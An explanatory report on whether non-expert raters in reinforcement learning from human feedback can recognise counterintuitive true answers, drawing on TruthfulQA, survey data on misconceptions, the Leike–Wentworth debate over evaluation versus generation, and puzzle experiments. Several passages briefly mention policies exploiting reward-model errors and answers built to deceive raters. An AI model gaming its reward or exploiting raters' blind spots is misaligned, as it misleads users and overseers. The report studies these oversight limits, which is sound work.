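# Whether non-expert raters can recognize correct counterintuitive answers they could not have produced

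## How ratings train a model, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers show people, called raters, several answers to the same question, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The raters are paid and often have no special knowledge of the subject.

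A rater may prefer an answer because it is true or because it sounds true. On most questions, both reasons lead to the same choice. But some correct answers are counterintuitive, meaning that most people find them less plausible than some wrong answer. RLHF can make a model more truthful than its raters if they can recognize correct answers of this kind that they could not have produced themselves, but if they reject those answers, the model learns to repeat their mistakes.

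### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later work has largely followed the same outline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. The test's stated aims did not include knowledge of the subjects that users ask about. OpenAI now has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and several lost the work because they had handed it to an AI, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

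InstructGPT's raters first wrote answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage depends on recall, meaning what raters can produce from their own memory or reasoning. The raters then ranked between four and nine model-generated answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Recognition matters at this stage because a rater can put a true answer first without having been able to write it.

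Next the developers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same question. Then

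P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Under this formula, the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice.

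The same equation can be solved for the rewards:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share of raters preferring A / share preferring B)

A split of 60 to 40 in favor of A therefore corresponds to a lead of about 0.41. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that it allows for a noisy or unreliable rater. It does allow for some raters choosing the worse answer of a pair, but if 60 raters in 100 prefer a false answer, the best fit gives that answer the higher reward. The introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise describes a high reward as meaning that the majority of people think the response is good.

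In the last stage the answering model, called the policy, trains against the reward model. It generates answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifts the policy toward higher scores. No person looks at these answers during this stage, though developers can collect fresh comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the cycle. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, since a policy that chases the reward without limit ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. With such a penalty the ideal result has an exact form, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes. For two answers it comes to

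new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1, purely for illustration, and a policy that at first gives A and B equally often. A 60–40 preference for A among raters multiplies the odds by about 58, and the policy now gives A 98% of the time. So the policy does not reproduce the split of opinion among its raters. It goes over almost entirely to the winning side, whichever side that is.

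In practice, a single reward model covers every question, so its prediction for one question depends partly on ratings of answers to other questions. It also predicts raters' choices only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and that reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by raters in their training data and 70% of those made by other raters.

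### A benchmark built from misconceptions

Testing whether any of this helps with counterintuitive truths requires questions that people tend to get wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 such questions for *TruthfulQA*, on subjects from health and law to proverbs and conspiracy theories. They chose questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, and dropped candidates from the first batch that GPT-3 consistently got right. They worried that a model trained to imitate text from the internet would pick up the false beliefs in it. Among the models they tested, the largest were generally the least truthful.

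This report uses one of the questions as an example throughout: "What percentage of the brain does a human typically use?" The popular answer is 10%, but the correct answer is virtually all of it. GPT-J, an open model of the time, answered about 20%.

The best model in the original tests, GPT-3 with a prompt telling it to avoid common myths, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, against a human baseline of 94%. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, and the prompt encouraged that reply. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human answers. The human baseline comes from one person, an outside researcher who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It is a fair target for a model, but it does not measure what ordinary raters believe about brains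 or knuckle-cracking.

The model scores are long out of date. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human baseline on a newer version of the test, which offers a choice between one true and one false answer. The questions matter more here than the scores, because they are a ready-made collection of cases in which a popular belief is false.

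### Three accuracies

Three different measurements go by the name of accuracy in this field, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- Recall accuracy is how often a person produces the right answer. Ask people what share of the brain humans use and count those who reply that it is nearly all.
- Recognition accuracy is how often a person picks the right answer on seeing it. Show people "nearly all of it" beside "about 10%" and count the choices.
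- Model accuracy is how often a policy trained on those choices gives the right answer when somebody asks it the question.

For truthfulness, the hope behind RLHF is that recognition accuracy exceeds recall accuracy and that model accuracy exceeds recognition accuracy. Either could hold without the other. Raters might recognize many truths they could not produce, while the model learns from them imperfectly. Or raters might be no better at picking correct answers than at producing them, but the model might still surpass them because they make different mistakes. If 60% of raters choose correctly on every question, the majority is always right, and the policy follows the majority. Some experiments have found models that outperform the people who rated them.

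Comparing recall with recognition requires correcting for guessing, which succeeds far more often in recognition. Someone who knows nothing about the brain will rarely come up with the right figure, but can pick it from two answers half the time by tossing a coin. If a fraction k of people recognize the correct answer and the rest toss a coin, the share who pick correctly is k + (1 − k)/2. A recognition accuracy of 60% therefore implies that only 20% recognized the answer. If 20% could also have produced it unprompted, seeing it did not help.

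People can also pick the correct answer for the wrong reason. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple statistical classifier six surface features of the answers in the two-choice TruthfulQA, such as the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. Without access to the questions, it still identified the true answer 69% of the time. It relied mostly on negation, which is unsurprising in a test about myths, where the true answer is often a denial. A rater who has noticed that surprising questions tend to have answers that debunk a myth could use the same cue without knowing anything about the subject.

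Lin and colleagues collected one figure for a person producing answers and one for a person recognizing them. The participant who wrote answers scored 94%. A second outside researcher, the validator, saw 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and chose the answer the benchmark counts as true on 93% of them. These figures do not establish that recognition confers no advantage, because they come from two different people, and the one who wrote answers could look things up and could have scored by declining to comment. Lin and colleagues also suspected that about half of the validator's disagreements with the benchmark were slips.

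Model accuracy alone doesn't settle the question either. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, so training on ratings clearly did not fill the model with its raters' misconceptions. But they did not ask the raters the same questions, so we can't tell whether the model was more or less accurate than the raters.

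Raters can reward a true answer only if the policy produces one, a further condition that is easy to overlook because most experiments satisfy it by design. If every answer on the screen gives 10% or 20%, both wrong, raters have no true answer to recognize.

### Three raters

How a person responds to a surprising truth depends on what they believed beforehand. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, the political scientists Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) distinguished the informed, who hold a correct belief, from the uninformed, who hold no belief, and the misinformed, who firmly hold a wrong one. Surveys usually count both the uninformed and the misinformed as people who do not know. The difference matters because uninformed people's guesses presumably cancel out over a large group, while misinformed people may all share the same error. When Kuklinski and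 colleagues quizzed Illinois residents about welfare, 90% of those who gave an answer were wrong about its share of the federal budget, and nearly two-thirds grossly overestimated it. Misinformed people should also be the ones who resist correction, and respondents in these surveys did tend to resist the facts unless the interviewers presented them very forcefully.

The question about the brain has all three kinds of rater. For *Neuromyths in Education* (2012), Dekker, Lee and colleagues asked 242 schoolteachers in Britain and the Netherlands, nearly all of them interested in brain science, whether it is correct that "we only use 10% of our brain". Among the British teachers, 26% correctly rejected the statement, 26% did not know, and 48% accepted it. The Dutch figures were 42%, 12% and 46%. Teachers who knew more about the brain in general believed slightly more of the survey's 15 myths.

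We can treat 100 of the British teachers as raters choosing between the truth, "nearly all of it", and the myth, "about 10%", and assume at first that seeing the answers changes nobody's mind. The 26 informed teachers pick the truth, the 48 misinformed ones pick the myth, and the 26 uninformed ones guess and split evenly. The truth gets 39 votes and the myth gets 61. Under the earlier formula, again with β = 0.1, a policy that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the myth about 99% of the time afterward.

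If 12 of the 48 misinformed teachers recognized the true answer when they saw it and preferred it to their own, the truth would win by 51 to 49, and the policy would lean toward it. The truth would also win, by 52 to 48, if all 26 uninformed teachers recognized it and no misinformed teacher changed their mind. Modest amounts of recognition can therefore reverse what the model learns, at least where opinion is this evenly divided. Where 80 or 90 people in 100 hold the misconception, there are too few uninformed raters to change the result, and the truth can win only if some misinformed raters change their minds.

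A misinformed rater has a harder task than an uninformed one, who has no prior view on the question and only has to find the true answer more plausible than its rival. The misinformed rater has to give up a belief, often after reading only a sentence or two from a machine, and the true answer looks to them like an error that a conscientious rater should mark down. Much of the available evidence concerns uninformed raters, and their success does not necessarily carry over to misinformed ones.

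The two are also hard to tell apart from the outside. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked the same people the same factual questions twice. Those who first said they were 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 95% the second time, while those equally certain of a wrong answer dropped to about 75%. Graham concludes that most confident errors in surveys are "miseducated" guesses, put together on the spot from half-relevant memories. Some of the 48% of British teachers who accepted the 10% figure were probably guessing this way. As raters they would still vote for the myth, and their votes would still add up instead of canceling out, but they may have less of a belief to give up when they see the true answer beside it.

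## The argument that judging an answer is easier than producing it

The hope that recognition exceeds recall rests on a general argument, which many AI researchers put as a slogan: "evaluation is easier than generation".

### The case for the slogan

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is easier than producing it. Many of his examples come from ordinary life. Spectators at a chess tournament or a football match can tell who is ahead, though few of them could play at that level. Shoppers compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less effort assessing work than their staff spend doing it, and if those assessments were no better than chance, promotions and dismissals would be a waste of time.

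Leike also cites figures from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes its authors over 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept the papers rated most highly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that accepted papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Two committees can also agree because they share a mistake. And the reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves, so their success is weak evidence of how well non-experts would judge.

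In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike explained how developers could build on this advantage. Training a model on people's own work brings it to a certain level, and having people judge the model's attempts should take it further, because judging is easier. An AI assistant can then help with the judging. Finding a bug in a program may be very hard, but once the assistant points it out, a person only has to confirm it. Judging the assistant should be easier still, so developers can repeat the step with a second assistant.

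Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that the slogan held "for a lot of tasks that we care about", but the 2022 essay lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers can't easily evaluate dietary supplements without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of bad ones.

Rating an answer is more like judging supplements than judging football or smartphones. A football match has a scoreboard, and anyone can try a phone for a week, but a rater who reads that people use nearly all of their brain gets no such feedback. Leike calls it an open question how much easier evaluation without that feedback is than generation, for instance when a reviewer judges code without running it.

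### Where the advantage comes from

Judging an answer can be easier than producing it because the answer reminds the judge of something they already know, because the judge can check the steps that lead to it, or because it gives the judge something to look up. These three advantages help with quite different kinds of claims.

Someone who can't think of the capital of Australia may know it at once on seeing "Canberra". Psychologists explain this by distinguishing what a person has stored in memory from what they can retrieve at a given moment. In a recognition test, the answer itself acts as a cue for retrieval. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone demonstrated the difference between storage and retrieval in 1966 by having students learn lists of words that fell into categories and then recall them. Students who received the category names as cues remembered more. When the students who had first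 tried without cues were later given the names, they also recalled words they had just missed, so those words must have been in memory.

A cue can only remind raters of things they have already come across. A rater who once read that brain scans show activity throughout the brain may remember it on seeing "nearly all of it", but one who never learned this has no memory to check the answer against. Cues can also bring back falsehoods. Many people have probably met the 10% figure more often than its correction, so the myth may be the answer that feels familiar. Memory should therefore help most with things people learned and half forgot, such as school geography, and help little with popular myths, where it may even do harm.

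Checking the steps requires no memory of the answer. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. Someone who factors 8,633 by trying the primes in order will reach 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt, but checking the answer "89 times 97" takes only one multiplication. Cook points out that with two 1,000-digit primes, a computer can still check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible.

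In computer science, a problem belongs, roughly, to the class P if a computer can solve it quickly, and to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, many problems are fundamentally easier to check than to solve, and Leike offers this as the formal version of the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

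This kind of check is very attractive for counterintuitive answers because it doesn't depend on how plausible they seem. A person who was sure that 8,633 was prime has to give up that belief after one multiplication. The answer is demonstrable, meaning that somebody can show it is correct from premises the judge already accepts, in this case the rules of arithmetic. Many puzzles also have demonstrable answers, and psychologists have studied how readily people accept them.

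Raters can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but they can't check how much of the brain people use with a calculation like that. An answer can make the claim somewhat easier to judge by including an argument. If we used only 10% of the brain, most brain injuries would be harmless, yet injuries almost anywhere in it have effects. The rater can check that inference, but they also have to accept the premise about injuries. If they don't already believe it, they have the same problem judging the premise as they had judging the original claim.

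A rater can look up the missing fact, and having a specific answer sometimes makes the search much easier. A patient who doesn't know what is wrong may search for their symptoms for hours, whereas one who has heard the name of a rare disease can read about it in minutes. On the brain question, having an answer helps little because searching for the question works just as well as searching for either answer. A search engine would therefore help the rater write an answer as much as judge one.

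Checking an answer can also take longer than producing it. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Even when good evidence exists, a rater still has to find it, understand it and trust it. Experiments that give raters sources or a search engine test whether they do so.

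### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the slogan in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the mathematics supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim". For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a computer program that halts, meaning it finishes instead of running forever, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

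The main reply in the comments is that people's confidence in the slogan comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter compares Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one, and a twelve-inch pile needs no instruments. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives an obscure one can send it back. Another commenter adds that "verifying" in complexity theory means checking a supplied proof. Outside mathematics, the proof would consist of reasoning and citations, and the writer of the obscure program supplied neither.

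Defenders of the objection answer that the hard cases may be deliberate. Someone trying to fool the customer will look for a pile that seems tall enough but isn't. They argue that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The first commenter responds that delegating work requires only a decent chance of catching errors, and that people can usually confirm a flaw once somebody points to it, even if it is hard to find. Leike also accepts that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. Some of this can apply even when a policy trained on ratings has no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raters approve of, including errors they fail to notice.

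The sand-pile reply is a good defense of delegating work but a weaker defense of ratings on counterintuitive questions. Sending back whatever one can't verify protects against errors, but it also means rejecting true answers that look wrong and come without a convincing proof. A rater ranking answers on a screen also can't ask for one that is easier to verify. They have to put one answer first, and if they can verify neither, they presumably choose the more plausible one. The reply does suggest that a model would need to offer a version of the true answer that even a skeptical rater can check.

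Another of Wentworth's objections concerns expertise. *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) begins with a remark by the programmer Paul Graham that people who aren't hackers can't tell who the good hackers are. Wentworth's main example is from 1774, when an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty scratched the arms of his wife and two children during a smallpox epidemic and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox. Dairy farmers knew that people who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox, and none of the three ever did. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that May. Wentworth argues that no reward would have saved the king, because he could not have told Jesty from the many people selling useless cures. The best doctors of the time would probably have warned him against Jesty.

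Jesty's method was effective but counterintuitive, and the people best placed to recognize that it worked were dairy farmers, who already knew about cowpox. Wentworth's main argument is that recognizing a correct answer depends on this kind of prior knowledge. Much of an expert's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask, and a non-expert doesn't acquire that skill by reading the expert's answer.

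Wentworth concedes that people can often tell which of several supposed experts is right more easily than they can work out the answer themselves. They can read a little about the subject and look at the experts' incentives. Jesty, for example, was willing to try the method on his own family. A rater comparing two answers from the same model can do some reading but learns nothing from incentives, because both answers have the same author. One reader of the essay suggested that real experts can also be recognized by how much time they spend correcting popular misconceptions. A second reader objected that sellers of quack remedies do the same, because claims of hidden knowledge attract buyers. So a rater shouldn't favor an answer for contradicting what everyone believes.

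In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of a long-running disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, to whether judging an answer is easier than producing it. Wentworth expects that most of the objects in an ordinary house have flaws that the owner would have paid to avoid. Buyers didn't know what to look for, so manufacturers had no reason to fix the flaws. Choosing the best refrigerator is also not a problem in NP, since buyers can't write down a test that the best one would pass.

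These examples are consistent with the slogan, because noticing what is wrong with a refrigerator is still easier than building a better one. As a commenter on the essay notes, Christiano's side claims only that evaluating a thing takes less work than making a thing of similar complexity. But the examples do show a gap in the argument as it applies to ratings, because judging can be easier than producing and still be too hard. Suppose 5 raters in 100 could have written the true answer, 30 recognize it when they see it, and 70 prefer the myth. Six times as many raters can recognize the answer as could have written it, but the myth still wins the vote 70 to 30, so the policy learns the myth.

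*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for AI agents that write software, describes the slogan as "being inverted" because models now produce complicated programs easily, and checking them reliably has become the harder problem. The paper compares what a model can produce with what people and their tests can check, whereas Leike's argument compares two abilities of the same person. Both can be true, since a rater may be better at judging programs than at writing them and still be unable to reliably check a model's programs as they become more complicated every year.

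### When judging takes the same skill

Wentworth's point about expertise has a counterpart in psychology. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue that people who lack a skill suffer a "dual burden" because they make mistakes and also lack what they need to notice them. Grammar is the clearest case, since a writer needs the same knowledge to produce a correct sentence as a reader needs to spot an incorrect one. If this were true of every subject, recognition accuracy would equal recall accuracy after correcting for guessing, and a model would learn nothing from raters' choices that it could not learn from their own answers.

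In four studies by Kruger and Dunning, students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humor, grammar or logic greatly overestimated their performance. The grammar study comes closest to a rating task. Some weeks after the test, the students with the lowest and highest scores returned, and each graded five tests completed by other students, ranging from weak to strong. The top scorers' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom scorers. Both groups then estimated their own standing again. The top scorers raised their estimates after seeing how others did, but the bottom scorers did not lower theirs, even though they had seen better answers than their own.

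The correlation of 0.37 may not reflect an ability to recognize good answers. Weak students could have achieved it by giving credit for every answer that matched their own, since even they get some questions right. That strategy would never detect a correct answer to a question they had got wrong, which raters must do if a model trained on their ratings is to surpass them. This part of the study was also small, with fewer than 40 students, and the graders saw answers without explanations that might have taught them the rule.

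Critics have attacked the more famous finding, that the least skilled overestimate themselves the most. The essay *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* argues that this pattern is a statistical artifact. It appears when researchers compare people's scores with their errors in estimating those scores, because the score is then part of both quantities. The pattern would appear even if skill had no connection with self-knowledge. If nobody had any idea how they did, and guesses at every skill level averaged the 50th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is between the 12th and 13th percentile, would overestimate by about 38 points, and the top quarter would underestimate by as much.

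This seriously weakens the claim that incompetence prevents people from seeing their own incompetence, to the extent that the claim rests on that pattern. It weakens the grading result much less, and that result matters more here. For that result, Kruger and Dunning compared the grades that students gave with other people's scores, so the grader's own score was not on both sides of the comparison.

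The same-skill argument fails where producing an answer takes something that judging it does not, such as a long search or a lucky idea. A rater can check the factors 89 and 97 by multiplying them, without knowing how to find them. The argument is stronger where checking an answer means redoing the work. Wei says that some data-processing programs, for example, take as long to verify as to write. The argument is strongest where misinformed raters can test an answer only against the belief that would have led them to the wrong one. Raters who believe that people use only 10% of their brains would give that figure themselves, and would also look for it when choosing between two answers.

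### How strong a case a surprising truth needs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives a rough idea of what it would take to change such a rater's mind. Suppose the rater is sure that one of two answers is correct, and gives the truth a 10% chance and the misconception 90%. The odds on the truth are then 1 to 9. After reading the case for the true answer, the rater should revise them as follows:

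new odds on the truth = old odds × strength of the case

The strength of the case is the probability of seeing such a case if the true answer is correct, divided by the probability of seeing it if the misconception is correct. An explanation that would turn up five times as often for a correct answer as for a wrong one has a strength of 5.

This rater will prefer the truth only if the strength of the case for it exceeds 9. But the false answer will usually come with an explanation too. If that explanation counts 3 to 1 in the false answer's favor, the odds on the truth fall to 1 to 27, and the case for the truth needs a strength above 27. An uninformed rater starts at even odds and will prefer whichever answer has the stronger case, so against the same false explanation a strength above 3 is enough.

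The table gives the probability that each rater assigns to the true answer after reading, assuming that the two explanations are independent pieces of evidence.

| Strength of the case for the truth | Misinformed rater, false answer unexplained | Misinformed rater, false answer explained (3 to 1) | Uninformed rater, false answer explained (3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 16% | 63% |
| 10 | 53% | 27% | 77% |
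| 30 | 77% | 53% | 91% |

The same model gave both answers, so its having given one is no reason to prefer it. The rater has to compare the support that comes with each. A proof that the rater can follow is extremely strong evidence, since a wrong answer almost never comes with a valid one, and it should change the mind of even a rater who starts out 90% confident in the misconception. The strength of a citation depends on how much the rater trusts the source. If the rater thinks the source is right 95% of the time on such questions and otherwise repeats the misconception, the citation favors the correct answer by 19 to 1. That is enough to change the same rater's mind if the misconception comes with no support, but not if it comes with an explanation that favors it by 3 to 1.

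The misinformed rater in this example is reasonable to reject a case with a strength of 5, given what they believe, so telling them to be more conscientious would not help.

Real raters differ in how sure they are. A case with a strength of 5 should persuade everyone whose confidence in an unexplained misconception is below 83%, and no one whose confidence is above that. Encouragingly, Graham found that people who claimed to be certain of a wrong answer later gave it a probability of only about 75%. If the remaining 25% goes to the truth, a strength of just over 3 is enough, or just over 9 if the false answer has its 3-to-1 explanation.

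## Experiments with puzzles whose answer can be worked out

A valid proof should persuade anyone who can follow it, even someone who starts out sure of a wrong answer. Psychologists have tested this with puzzles that most people get wrong, even though a sentence or two is enough to prove the right answer.

In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the solver must find the price of a ball that is $1 cheaper than a bat, given that buying both costs $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. The most common answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

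In the Paul-and-Linda puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people choose "cannot be determined", because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

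Neither puzzle requires outside knowledge, and nearly everyone who gets the bat and ball wrong gives the same wrong answer. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 28% of participants answered 5 cents, 68% answered 10 cents, and only about 2% gave any other figure. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, which tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 44% answered correctly and 53% answered 10 cents. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites an earlier experiment in which people who answered 10 cents were, on average, over 80% confident. These people resemble misinformed raters, except that they formed their wrong belief only seconds earlier.

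### Seeing the right answer

Sirota and Juanchich (2018), in *Effect of response format on cognitive reflection*, compared recall with recognition. They gave 452 British adults seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. One group wrote their own answers, another chose between the correct answer and the popular wrong one, and a third chose from four options.

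The three groups solved about the same number of puzzles, although there were good reasons to expect that choosing would be easier. Someone who sees "5 cents" can check that the prices add up, someone whose own answer is missing from the list learns that it must be wrong, and someone who has no idea can guess. On the test's first item, which in the usual order is the bat and ball, 39.5% wrote the correct answer, 29% picked it from two options, and 38% picked it from four. With only about 150 people in each group, the lower figure for two options could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the correct answer helped. The people who chose from options finished faster than those who wrote their own answers.

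The usual correction for guessing doesn't work for this item. It assumes that people who don't recognize the right answer choose at random, so at least half of those given two options should have been right. Only 29% were, so most of the others must have preferred 10 cents rather than guessed. Across the whole test, the two-option version also produced more of the popular wrong answers than the other versions did, presumably because people who would have made a different mistake no longer had that option.

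This result is discouraging for the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Checking "5 cents" takes one addition, far less work than checking most claims a rater has to judge, yet few people seem to have done it.

### Being told the right answer

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick's *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023) covers 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat and ball problem. In two versions, the pair cost $110 and the bat cost $100 more than the ball, so the correct answer was $5 and the common wrong answer was $10. One version asked people to consider, before responding, whether the answer could be $5. Most still answered $10, according to *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*, an economist's post about the paper on the blog Marginal Revolution. The other version stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter the number 5 in the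 blank, but 23% still did not.

Meyer and Frederick also tested how people responded to learning that 10 was wrong, and divided respondents into three groups. The "reflective" solved the puzzle at the first attempt. The "careless" answered 10 but changed it to 5 when told it was wrong. The "hopeless" were "unable or unwilling to compute the correct response" even then. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that almost half of the online participants kept their answer after hearing that it was wrong.

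Careless raters matter most for a model that learns from ratings. Reflective raters could have written the correct answer themselves, so their choices add nothing that their own answers would not. Careless raters could add something because they can find the correct answer, but they don't look for it until somebody tells them that the popular one is wrong. Ordinary rating tasks only show them two answers that disagree, which was not enough of a warning in Sirota and Juanchich's experiment.

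#### Were they paying attention?

Many readers of the 23% figure suspected that participants weren't trying. In *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter points out that Google Consumer Surveys, one of the services Meyer and Frederick used, blocks a web page until the visitor answers a question. Visitors want to get past the question quickly and lose nothing by answering it wrong. Marginal Revolution's author would have liked a version that paid people for correct answers, but doubts that payment would change the results much.

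A commenter who writes as one of the paper's authors replies that 80% of those who failed typed "10". That is about 18% of all respondents, and only about 5% gave some other wrong answer. People who wanted to finish quickly could have copied a single digit, as the instruction told them to. Those who typed "10" apparently subtracted one price from the other instead, which is more work.

Other results in the discussion also suggest that the errors aren't simply due to haste. One study added a yellow icon above the puzzle and a warning that many people get it wrong because they don't check their answer. Mechanical Turk workers then took 33 seconds instead of 22, but their success rate fell from 34% to 25%. On eLab, another source of participants, the time rose from 21 to 37 seconds and the success rate from 43% to 52%. Of 22 Yale undergraduates who made the common error, 16 chose to receive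 $2 if they were right rather than $1 for certain, which is a bad bet for anyone who knows they have rushed. Large rewards seem to help somewhat. One comment cites an experiment by Benjamin Enke and colleagues in which the chance of winning a month's salary raised the success rate of students in Nairobi by 13 percentage points.

A better explanation for many of the 23% is that they suspected a trick. It is odd for a test to give away its answer, and a person who distrusts the instruction will ignore it and do the calculation, which leads most people to $10. These respondents were paying attention in a sense, but they did not check whether $5 worked. The commenter who writes as an author suggests that money could make people more suspicious, but thinks it would more likely reduce errors.

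So inattention probably explains part of the failure, but not most of it. It also matters less for training a model than for psychology, because raters who do the easy subtraction and vote for 10 affect the model the same way whether or not they were paying attention.

#### Defending one's own answer

Another of Meyer and Frederick's experiments suggests that producing a wrong answer makes it harder to see the error. According to *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from the business school at Meyer's university, CUHK, they told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. Another group worked out the prices themselves, and most gave the same two figures. Meyer and Frederick then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices wrongly said they did, but three-quarters of those who had produced them made that mistake.

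Almost everybody can do this subtraction, so the second group had the skill to check, but the answer they had just reached kept them from using it. This is a problem for any procedure that has raters work out their own answer before they see the model's. The result also suggests that the wording of an answer matters. "The ball costs $10" leaves the reader to work out the bat's price, whereas an answer that gives both prices lets a reader who has not already committed to $10 see the error.

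### Arguments

Showing people the correct answer with an argument for it helps far more than showing the answer alone. Trouche and colleagues asked 42 students in Paris to solve the bat and ball puzzle and two similar ones. After each answer, the student read a printed argument by an earlier participant and could change their mind. The arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious" that might convey confidence. Students who had answered incorrectly and read an argument for the correct answer switched 45% of the time. No student who had answered correctly switched after reading an argument for a wrong answer.

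Developers would want this one-way movement from raters. It also helps explain why the other 55% didn't change their answers. Across the experiments in which they gave people a single argument, Trouche and colleagues found that the least confident people were no more likely to switch than the most confident. If people had been weighing the argument as ordinary evidence, the least confident should have switched most readily. This is probably because a proof is overwhelming to those who follow it and has little effect on those who don't.

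Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, ran larger experiments with the Paul-and-Linda puzzle. They paid participants 50 cents each through Mechanical Turk, which put them in much the same position as paid raters. Participants answered the puzzle, received more information and answered again. In one experiment, 295 people read either a complete argument that covered both possibilities for Linda or an incomplete one, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". Of those who first gave the popular wrong answer, 49.6% switched to the correct one after reading a complete argument, and 22.2% did so after reading an incomplete one.

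Of the 59 people who switched after a complete argument, 39 could give a complete argument of their own, as could 18 of the 26 who switched after an incomplete one. The second result is encouraging, because those 18 must have worked out the missing steps themselves. About a third of all those who switched could not write down a full justification. They may have trusted the argument without quite following it, or understood it and explained it badly.

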